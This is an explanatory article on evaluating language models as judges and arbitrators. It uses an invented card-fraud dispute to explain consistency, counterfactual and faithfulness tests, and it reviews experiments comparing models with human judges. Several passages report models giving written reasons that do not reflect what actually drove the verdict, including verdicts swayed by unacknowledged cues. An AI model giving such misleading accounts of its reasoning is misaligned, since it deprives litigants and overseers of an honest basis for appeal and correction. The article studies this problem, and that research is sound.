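# Reliability and reasoning of language models as decision-makers in adjudication

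## Language models as judges and arbitrators, and what can be checked

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Researchers have begun to give these models legal disputes to decide, mostly in simulated tribunals, where a model decides an invented or adapted case and other models sometimes play the parties. Some courts and arbitration bodies already use models to help prepare decisions that bind real people. Reading a model's decision is a poor way to find out whether it is sound, because a model can write orderly legal prose in support of a wrong outcome as well as a right one. Checking soundness requires tests based on the job an arbiter has to do.

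### What an arbiter does

An arbiter is the person or model that decides a case. Judges are arbiters whom the state appoints. Arbitrators are private, and the parties agree by contract to accept their decision, called an award. Both do much the same work. The arbiter starts from a record of the facts, exhibits, legal texts and arguments that the parties have put forward. After hearing both sides, the arbiter determines what happened from the record, identifies the authority (the statute, treaty article, precedent or contract clause that governs the outcome) and applies it. The arbiter also gives the losing side reasons for the decision.

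In an invented dispute, a thief steals a woman's bank card on a Saturday afternoon and spends €640 with it that evening in an electronics shop, entering the correct PIN. She reports the theft on Sunday morning and asks her bank to refund the money. Clause 9 of the card contract requires the bank to refund payments made by a thief, however late the theft is reported, unless the bank proves that the cardholder kept her PIN with the card. The bank suspects that she did, but she denies it, and nobody has found her wallet.

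The record doesn't establish where the PIN was, but an arbiter must still decide the case. The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. Clause 9 puts the burden on the bank, so the bank must pay. If the clause had required the cardholder to prove that she kept the PIN elsewhere, she would lose on the same evidence.

### How a model decides a case

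Using a language model as a judge starts with writing a prompt. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal. Their system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the case materials, told the model to act as an appeals judge and either affirm or reverse. The record follows as plain text and has to fit within the model's input limit. GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but the trial judgment ran to roughly 229,000. Posner and Saran therefore had the model summarise the long documents and gave it the summaries, which risked losing details that mattered.

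The model then produces its answer token by token, usually including written reasoning (chain of thought) and a verdict. Some of the reasoning may be hidden. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found that GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, generated an average of 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI billed the researchers for those tokens but did not show them the text.

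A language model draws each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the same case can come out differently on another run. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. For GPT-4o the setting runs from 0 to 2, and Posner and Saran chose 0.7. They also used seeds, numbers that fix the sequence of random draws, so that they could change one feature of the case while keeping the randomness the same. Repeating a case over many seeds gives a large sample of answers from a single model. Those answers differ only by chance, whereas human judges differ because they have had different experiences.

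### Deciding, drafting and advising

A model can decide a dispute alone, draft a decision for a human who signs it, or advise on a single question.

Judges keep the most control over a decision when a model only advises them. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes how a US federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed the use of the model and found its answer helpful, though the point did not determine the outcome.

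Most of the legal trouble has arisen over drafting. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a scheme in which a model drafts a recommended award and a human arbitrator revises and issues it. Emarat Al Youm's *«قضاء أبوظبي» تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's judicial department began operating the first phase of a platform to support judicial decisions in September 2026, also under human supervision. The difficulty is telling when the person who signs a decision is no longer the one making it.

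In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award for a South African arbitrator in 1999. The losing company tried to have the award set aside because a clerk had written it, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it. The court's test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", regardless of who typed the first draft. Milo expects courts to apply the same test to software. In *FJL v TGO*, a South African judgment of July 2026, Justice Ingrid Opperman listed 11 discrepancies in a colleague's ruling, including a citation to a case that does not exist. She made no finding that the colleague had used AI, but wrote that a litigant's right to a fair hearing would be breached if "the true decision-maker was a machine". Milo also cites a report that the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had in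 effect delegated the decision to an AI tool. Invented citations prompted the suspicion in both *FJL v TGO* and the Quebec case, but a judge who signs an error-free AI draft without reading it would leave no such evidence.

Quebec's courts have since set much stricter limits for their own judges. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) summarises their guidelines as allowing judges to use a model to correct or translate text they have written themselves, or to locate information in a specified set of sources, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. A Quebec judge therefore could not work the way the American Arbitration Association's arbitrators do. This is partly because parties to an arbitration can agree to a procedure that nobody could impose on them in court.

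When a model decides alone, the main question is whether the parties' consent is enough to make its award enforceable. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that the Federal Arbitration Act, as now written, does not allow US courts to enforce awards made without human involvement. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), also calls enforceability questionable. But she points out that the 1925 Act basically tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and the parties may have agreed to a machine. In an early test, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but in December 2025 a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without resolving the issue. In court cases, suing the decision-maker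 personally looks unpromising. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports a US ruling that the judge was immune.

Most experiments test a model that decides alone, but in the schemes now in use, a human reviews the model's draft at the end. The experiments therefore measure errors in the draft. How many of those errors remain in the final decision depends on how carefully the human reads the draft.

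### Models that grade other models

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" usually refers to a model that grades the output of other models, not one that adjudicates disputes. The model might pick the better of two summaries or score an answer for safety. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in measuring models, training them and labelling data. This grading involves no parties or burden of proof, and the only authority the model applies is a scoring instruction.

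Findings from that field about how a model reads and compares texts are still worth carrying over, since a model arbiter does that too. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), for example, added superficial cues, such as a text's source or age, to prompts that asked models to choose between two answers. The models often changed their verdicts without acknowledging the cue. The models were of the GPT-4o generation and the texts were not legal documents, so the result is a reason to run the same test on an arbiter but does not predict the outcome.

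Claims that a model grader agrees with people carry over much less well. Chehbouni and colleagues separate reliability (repeating the procedure gives the same score) from validity (the score measures what it is supposed to). Researchers usually argue for validity by showing that a model's scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings can be questionable themselves. On one popular benchmark for summaries, human raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies defined the same quality differently and had models rate it on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

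Researchers sometimes use models to grade a model arbiter's reasons. Raina and colleagues had three models grade the reasons that GPT-5.4 wrote. On thoroughness, the graders' agreement with one another was 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but their correlations with the average rating of three law students were only 0.16 to 0.33. Nearly all the students' ratings were near the top of the scale, which lowers such correlations, so the mismatch may be less severe than it looks.

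### Four checks on one card payment

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match an outcome fixed in advance as correct. In the card dispute that outcome is a refund, so a model that orders one passes. That is weak evidence, and more cases don't necessarily make it stronger. GPT-5.4 agreed with the European Court of Human Rights in 77 to 82 percent of the 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases that Raina and colleagues scored, depending on the prompt. A program that answered "violation" every time would have scored 77 percent. Accuracy also didn't track the quality of the model's reasons. On a five-point scale, the law students rated the reasons 4.27 on average when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong.

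If the model decides the card dispute twenty times, ordering a refund in twelve runs and finding for the bank in eight, then the first result was partly luck. Consistency is the share of decisions that stay the same when the arbiter decides the same case again, and this arbiter fails on it. Its operator could lower the temperature and get twenty refunds out of twenty. That wouldn't show that the model had considered the record, because a program that ignored the record and always printed "refund" would be just as consistent.

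A counterfactual test can expose such a program. The tester changes one element of the case and checks whether the verdict changes when it should, and only then. Suppose the police recover the wallet and photograph it with the PIN on a slip of paper beside the empty card slot. Under clause 9 the cardholder should now lose. The steady arbiter still orders a refund, so its original verdict can't have depended on the burden of proof. The tester also needs changes that should make no difference, such as giving the cardholder another occupation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) describes a Chinese benchmark that changes one fact, such as the defendant's sex, and leaves the rest alone. The same survey found that most legal evaluations concentrate on accuracy and reasoning and pay little attention to trustworthiness, the category in which it includes fairness tests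 of this kind.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) state this requirement formally in *Which Changes Matter?*. Let x be a case, f(x) the arbiter's verdict and τ(x) the case after an edit. The new verdict, f(τ(x)), should equal f(x) if the edit is legally irrelevant, and the new correct outcome if the edit is material. Their "alignment" formula counts any change of verdict after a material edit as a success, even a change to another wrong answer, so they score correctness separately.

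In a test on short Chinese criminal cases, GPT-5.2 had to name the applicable statutes. It scored 0.74 out of 1 for alignment on material edits. Only about 6 percent of its answers stayed the same under irrelevant edits designed to mislead it, so it often reacted to changes it should have ignored. The central charge probably changed less often than the full answer, because each answer was a set of statutes and adding or dropping one article presumably counts as a change.

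Suppose a better arbiter passes all of these tests. It orders the refund every time on the original record and rejects the claim every time the photograph is added. But when it rejects the claim, it writes that the cardholder reported the theft too late. That can't be the reason, because she reported it just as late in the original version and won. If the tester moves her call to a few minutes after the theft and keeps the photograph, she still loses. The photograph changed the verdict, but the stated reasons never mention it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict, and this arbiter lacks it even though it gets every outcome right. This harms the cardholder, because she will spend her appeal proving when she telephoned.

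Human judges can also leave out of their written reasons what influenced them. Posner and Saran note that in an earlier experiment a sympathetic defendant swayed federal judges, who never mentioned sympathy in their reasons. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports that language models can name an authority without depending on it. Seven models of modest size named the correct authority at least two-thirds of the time when told to, yet on one of the four benchmarks, changing the authority changed the verdict in at most 22 percent of cases.

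A faithful explanation does not guarantee a good decision either. An arbiter that rejects every claim because "people who lose their cards are careless", and says so, has faithfully reported a bad reason.

### Why real judgments make a poor answer key

Measuring accuracy requires a list of correct outcomes, and published judgments seem to provide thousands of them. One problem is that the model may have been trained on them. Raina and colleagues found in early trials that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones, so they used only judgments published from April 2025 onward. GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so it may have included roughly half of their cases. They could have avoided the overlap by testing an older model, but the results would then have applied to that model rather than to GPT-5.4.

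Published judgments are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Posner and Saran point out that the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion. Good performance on published cases therefore doesn't show that a model can handle ordinary disputes, such as one over a €640 card payment.

A published judgment also omits the record of the case. The court writes its own account of the facts after hearing both sides. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about material sent to a prisoner, the European Court accepted that the interference had a legal basis because neither party disputed it. GPT-5.4 had not seen the parties' submissions, and under one of the prompts it leaned towards finding the interference unlawful. This is a mistake when measured against the judgment, but the model lacked the information the Court relied on.

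The correct outcome is sometimes disputed. Appeals judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2004 that aiding and abetting a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. In 2013 they overturned the conviction of Momčilo Perišić, a former Yugoslav army chief, because they found no such direction. In another case in 2014, they held that the law contains no such requirement. A model that upholds Perišić's conviction is therefore wrong under the 2013 judgment, though arguably right under the 2014 one.

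Lawyers also disagree about what an arbiter should weigh. Formalism means deciding by legal rules alone, while realism means also considering justice, policy or sympathy, and the two can lead to different answers on the same record. Testers who invent cases still face this disagreement, but they can write the clause, set the facts and keep the case out of the training data. Invented cases are usually tidier than those that reach a hearing.

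## Comparison with human judges on controlled cases

Researchers can give the same invented case to human judges and to a model. Legal scholars had tested two such cases on US federal judges before Posner and Saran gave the same materials to language models.

Both are factorial experiments. The experimenter picks a few features of a case, writes two versions of each, and produces every combination. In the stolen-card dispute, the photograph of the wallet could be in the record or missing, and the cardholder could be a nurse or a professional gambler, which makes four versions. Comparing the two versions that include the photograph with the two that don't gives the photograph's effect averaged over both occupations. The four results also show whether occupation affects decisions only when the photograph is missing. Each human judge decides one version, so the human results compare different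 groups of judges, while a model can decide every version many times.

### The war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) adapted the Perišić appeal for 31 federal judges, who each had under an hour to affirm or reverse the conviction. Half the judges received a precedent supporting the conviction, the 2014 decision against the "specific direction" requirement, and half received one supporting reversal, the 2004 decision in favour of the requirement. The study also varied the defendant, who was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

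A formalist judge would follow the precedent and ignore who the defendant was. The federal judges came closer to doing the opposite. When the precedent supported conviction, they upheld Vuković's conviction every time but Horvat's only 40 percent of the time. Overall, they upheld about 65 percent of convictions when the precedent supported them and about 86 percent when it didn't. No theory of judging would predict that difference, and it may be due to chance because there were so few judges. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent more than the judges had and were less influenced by the defendant.

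Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it. The rate fell by a statistically significant 22 percentage points when the precedent opposed it. Swapping Horvat for Vuković had no significant effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the paper was first posted in January 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

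Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was a formalist, like the students. But when the precedent supported reversal, it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions, while the students upheld roughly 60 percent. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so even a strict formalist could have departed from it. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o generally leans towards affirming, since appeal courts affirm most of the decisions they review.

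GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models that could take in the full documents, sympathy effects appeared in four of eight tests. They think the summaries had probably removed the cues. That explanation fits poorly with their own account of the materials, which places the details about the defendant only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received word for word. Differences between the models seem more likely to be the cause, because the effects varied in direction. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher toward him at one temperature setting and showed no effect at the other.

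Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent model tested, showed no sympathy effect. Its rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by 58 to 60 percentage points on average, about the same gap as for a model that followed the precedent in every run. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went against the precedent at one temperature setting. In twelve of the fourteen repeat tests, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', and both exceptions were tests of GPT-4.1.

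GPT-4o had one clear advantage over the judges in that it never wrote reasons for affirming and then voted to reverse. Three of the 31 judges did, though they were working under time pressure.

### A road accident and two possible laws

Critics of the first study pointed out that few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore used a much more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. The model this time was OpenAI's GPT-5, which received the original materials in full.

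Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car her friend is driving. A court has already set damages for her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials describe it, caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard, which is looser and calls for judgment. They apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. The accident always happens in one of the two states while the friends live in the other, so the rule and the standard always give opposite answers. The third feature is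 how sympathetic the parties are. For example, one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

Three features with two versions each make eight conditions. GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

| Court sits in | Accident in | Both lived in | Sympathetic party | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Kansas | 1 of 3 | 25 of 25 |
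| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Kansas | 2 of 2 | 25 of 25 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 4 of 4 | 25 of 25 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Nebraska | 3 of 4 | 25 of 25 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 7 of 13 | 25 of 25 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Nebraska | 9 of 12 | 25 of 25 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Kansas | 2 of 11 | 25 of 25 |
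| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Kansas | 4 of 12 | 25 of 25 |

GPT-5 followed the law in 100 percent of its runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. A score of 100 percent is hard to reach by a shortcut, because a program that always answered "Nebraska", always chose the place of the accident or always sided with the sympathetic party would be right in only four of the eight conditions.

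The judges' overall score depends on how the conditions are weighted. Forty-eight of the 61 judges sat in the imaginary South Dakota court, where they followed the law 46 percent of the time, while 10 of the 13 judges in Wyoming followed it. Giving all eight conditions equal weight raises the judges' overall score to 61 percent.

Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges this time, but the damages cap may have. When the law gave Parker the full $750,000, 23 of 33 judges followed it, but when the law cut her award to $250,000, only 9 of 28 did. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion and regard it as an attempt to do justice, since the materials describe the injuries in gruesome detail. Judges applied the cap less often than they should have, by 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, as one would expect if a vague law gives a judge more discretion.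 Posner and Saran admit that the sample is too small to establish the explanation.

Many of the judges had also misread the law. In South Dakota, 14 of the 26 who departed from the expected answer wrote that the friends lived in different states. That was true by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened.

Posner and Saran then tried seven other models. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

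| Model | Reasoning model | Followed the law | Accuracy varied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% | Nothing tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 100% | Nothing tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 92% | Court |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% | Court, accident location |
| o4-mini | Yes | 79% | Accident location |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 75% | Court, accident location |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 50% | Accident location |
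| GPT-4.1 | No | 50% | Court |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it followed South Dakota's standard in every run and Wyoming's rule in none. It seems to have chosen the state where the friends lived regardless of what the court's law required, so it was perfectly consistent but failed the counterfactual test completely. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90 percent, so a newer model is not necessarily a better arbiter.

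GPT-4o's mistakes closely resembled the judges'. All 21 occurred in South Dakota when the law required the cap, and all 21 let Parker avoid it. Twelve included the same error about where the friends lived. In seven, GPT-4o gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing its law, which none of the 17 judges who went wrong in those conditions did. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout also tended to avoid the cap.

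### What 200 runs without an error show

An arbiter with a perfect score may still have a small error rate. If an arbiter errs with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 200 trials this is 1.5 percent, and an arbiter with a higher error rate would very probably have made at least one error.

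GPT-5's 200 decisions covered eight versions of one case, with 25 runs of each, so the 1.5 percent bound applies only to further runs of the same eight prompts. For any single version, 25 runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11 percent. A model that gets a version right once will probably get it right again, so one could also count each version as a single trial. Eight successes in eight trials rule out only error rates above about 31 percent. None of these figures measures how GPT-5 would handle a different accident, let alone a contract dispute.

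Posner and Saran accept the point. They compare repeated runs to asking one individual the same question many times, and say they wanted to measure the model's average response, not simulate 200 judges. They are exploring real cases in a forthcoming paper, *Artificial Appellate Courts*. Neither of their published studies includes a model released in 2026.

GPT-5 might also have seen the answers during training. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part, and a model that knew this might have treated the choice between the two laws differently. Posner and Saran showed GPT-5 the case materials and asked whether Kansas had a cap. It said yes, but this is weak evidence that it didn't know about the ruling, because the materials state that Kansas had one. GPT-5 also failed to continue the 2019 judgment from its opening and to fill in gaps in passages.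 It never correctly identified the study the materials came from, and several times credited the law professor Cass Sunstein. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5 was reciting a memorised answer, but they can't rule out some influence from training, because a model can absorb the gist of a text without being able to reproduce it.

Changing one detail of a prompt may also lead a model to assume others, so the tester changes more than intended. Posner and Saran therefore ran a version in which they told GPT-5 that it was in a research experiment and that they had deliberately chosen the court, the accident location and the parties' characters. GPT-5 again followed the law every time. But if it had already recognised the original version as a test, comparing the two versions can't show how it would decide a case it believed was real.

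### Whether South Dakota law has one right answer

Half of GPT-5's perfect score depends on Klerman and Spamann's reading of South Dakota law, which Posner and Saran doubt. The state's courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law. Under it, a court weighs where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to one of its comments, when both parties live in the same state, that state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. The South Dakota Supreme Court applied the law of the shared home state in two decisions, and Klerman and Spamann argue that the standard has become close to a rule. Posner and Saran reply that the Restatement lets a court apply another state's law for several reasons, including the court's view of which state has the better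 law.

Posner and Saran give the example of a judge who applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the hospital treatment were all in Kansas. The example is awkward because the same opinion suggests that the driver may have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, a remark their own appendix lists as a factual error.

Under Klerman and Spamann's reading, 29 of 61 judges got the law wrong, but if South Dakota allowed either answer, only the three who departed from Wyoming's rule did. Two of those three relied on a "public policy exception" to avoid the cap, so even they had some legal argument. The fairest count is probably between those two numbers, because the 14 South Dakota judges who mistook where the friends lived made an error under either reading, even if their answer was permissible.

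GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 100 South Dakota runs. If the law allows two answers, those runs show only that GPT-5 consistently chose one of them, not that it was right 100 times. An operator who used it for every such claim would in effect turn the standard into a rule.

### Strict rule-following as a virtue or a fault

*The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden, 2024) traces the wish for law that leaves nothing to the judge back at least to Jeremy Bentham. In the strongest form of this ideal, a machine could apply the law without human judgment. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better than the federal judges.

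Legal realists dispute the standard, partly by describing how judges behave. *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*, by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, summarises a prominent version in which judges use their power to advance their political goals. Someone could accept that account and still want judges to stop, so the objection to a formalist machine also needs the claim that judges *should* sometimes depart from a rule. Posner and Saran argue that no legislature foresees every dispute, and that judges who bend a rule when it would produce an absurd or cruel result help to keep public confidence in the law.

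They also note that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did, which they take as a decisive reason to reject the idea that it was a better judge than the professionals. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weaker than it seems, because students might be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's manner but much worse at finding facts or running a trial, and the experiment tested only the first of these abilities.

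How persuasive the realist case is depends on what influenced the judges. In the war crimes appeal, it was apparently the defendant's character, which has nothing to do with the legal question. Treating Vuković more harshly because he was rude about the tribunal is hard to defend as wisdom. Posner and Saran note that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time of the alleged crimes, but no judge gave that reason.

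Realists have a much stronger case on the damages cap. The view that an injured person should receive full compensation doesn't depend on liking her, and Posner and Saran count fourteen state supreme courts that have struck down such caps. The Kansas Supreme Court did so about a year after the last judges took part in the experiment, so those who avoided the cap arguably anticipated a change in the law. A formalist can answer that the Kansas court changed the law openly and gave reasons that anyone could contest, whereas most of the judges who avoided the cap in the experiment never mentioned it.

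Departing from the rules can also do harm. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Many judges also weighed the seriousness of the charge and the danger to the public. A statistical model that predicted the risk of failing to appear could have reduced jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Bail in New York had a single measurable aim, which most legal questions lack. Posner and Saran suggest letting AI decide low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, with human judges able to review the results.

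Posner and Saran suggest that the models follow rules so strictly because they have learned the "official story" of judging. Judges write opinions as though the law alone decided the case, and a model trained on those opinions learns to decide that way. On this view, formalism is close to a fixed trait of the models. Posner and Saran tried to change it by rewording the prompt, but mostly failed.

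Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, provide evidence for a different explanation. They ran six experiments, collecting about 50,000 decisions on short written scenarios in which the legal rule conflicted with the just outcome. Laypeople and legal professionals, including some judges, decided the same scenarios as GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to decide by justice. The human participants balanced law and justice.

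These models seem to have pursued only the aim named in their instructions, since a model that always favored rules would have kept applying them when told to do justice. That fits the choice-of-law result, because Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was a federal judge whose task was to determine which state's law applied. It also gives whoever writes the instructions a great deal of power. A court that wanted its model to temper rules with fairness couldn't count on instructions to produce that mixture. However, Katz and Zamir's three models all date from 2024 or 2025 and do not include the reasoning models that scored 100 percent on the road accident case.

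Katz and Zamir explain in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many lawyers expect written reasons to make judges think harder and keep closer to the law. In the experiments with models, however, neither requiring reasons nor supplying precedents changed the decisions much. The models' decisions also varied far less than people's, which Katz and Zamir consider generally a virtue in a decision-maker, though one with drawbacks. One drawback is that where the law is unsettled, a model that always gives the same answer deprives appeal courts of the competing answers they could compare if judges disagreed.

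### Sentencing, where no rule fixes the answer

In criminal sentencing, the law usually sets a range and lets the judge choose within it, so there is no single correct sentence to compare a model's answer with. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) instead compares models with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same offenders under three kinds of prompt: with no examples, with a few worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

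The researchers measured accuracy by using the judges' average sentence as a stand-in for the right one. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers take this to suggest that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

The measure favours any judge or model that avoids extreme sentences. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime. Their average is 8 years, and they miss it by 2.4 years on average. A program that prints "10 years" for every such offender misses by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, although it ignores the facts of the case and is always two years harsher than the average. The average itself may also be wrong, if judges as a group are too severe or too lenient about a crime. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. The comparison does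 establish that the models' sentences were neither erratic nor far from ordinary judicial practice. It also establishes that two offenders in identical cases would be more likely to receive similar sentences from a model than from two judges, which defendants have good reason to care about.

A useful further test would vary the facts of the case in a factorial design. The researchers could have added a previous conviction to one version and an early guilty plea to another, then checked whether the models' sentences changed as much as the judges' did.

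Two pilot studies have used real cases, whose facts vary. *Comparing AI and Human judges* found a strong correlation between the sentences models predicted and those courts imposed. This suggests that the models can distinguish more serious cases from less serious ones, but it doesn't show that they predicted the right sentence lengths, because a model that predicted twice the actual sentence in every case would still correlate perfectly.

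*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. The models agreed with the humans in 56 to 68 percent of cases. That is modest agreement if each decision was simply to grant or refuse parole, because always choosing the more common outcome would have matched the humans at least half the time. Where they disagreed with the humans, the models consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. This policy preference looks very different from the formalism they showed when a rule supplied the answer.

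## Repeating a case across runs, models and versions

An arbiter's verdict can change even when the record and the prompt stay the same. The same model may answer differently on a second run, another developer's model may lean the other way, or a new version of the model may decide differently. Running a case twenty times on one model will expose the first problem but not the other two, because a model that leans towards companies can favour them in all twenty runs.

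### Chance between runs

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 500 cases that had divided panels of US federal appeals judges. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into five paragraphs, changed the names and presented both sides' arguments with equal strength. Each model then decided every case 20 times at temperature 0, the setting that should minimize randomness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose different winners across runs in 10.6 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4 percent.

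A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 runs gave a different answer from the rest, so these figures depend heavily on the number of runs. If a model has a 5 percent chance of giving its less common answer on each run, that answer will appear at least once in 20 runs about 64 percent of the time, but in five runs only about 23 percent of the time.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same considerations differently, for example on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. Someone who read only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the model had also reached the opposite result.

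*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models on 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Ireland. When the models were given only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in 97 percent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 93 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92 percent, each at the higher of two reasoning settings. The figure for the small model Magistral was 71 percent, where the lowest possible score is 50. At 97 percent, two runs of the same case would disagree roughly 3 to 6 percent of the time.

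There is little evidence that this reflects progress since 2024. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of questions, and even on those it gave its more common answer at least half the time. Its average on Suttle and Lillis's measure must therefore have been at least 94.7 percent, close to Sonnet 4.5's. The question's difficulty probably matters more than the model's age. GPT-5 never varied in Posner and Saran's road accident experiment, where the materials pointed to one answer.

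Models from late 2026 still vary in their answers when a prompt is repeated. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked seven of them whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. The task resembles the part of an arbiter's job that involves reading a record and making a finding. Each model had to return a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent each of the 70 prompts five times in one day, through two online services for each model. The table shows how many of the prompts produced differing answers on each service.

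| Model | Label changed | Cited passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 and 0 | 11 and 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 and 10 | 11 and 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 and 10 | 23 and 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 and 14 | 42 and 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 and 18 | 20 and 25 |

One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and take ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 found that this requirement was met, citing a study that used ten meters. In another, it found that the requirement was not met, citing a different study in the same document that tested each meter only twice. In the other three runs, it answered that it could not determine whether the requirement was met.

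Lowering the temperature no longer does much to reduce variation between runs. Eight of Suzuki's fourteen combinations of model and service rejected a temperature of 0, and the four Google ones accept the setting without applying it. Even at temperature 0, a computer rounds numbers as it adds them, so the total can vary slightly with the order of the additions, which can depend on what other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects the rest of the answer.

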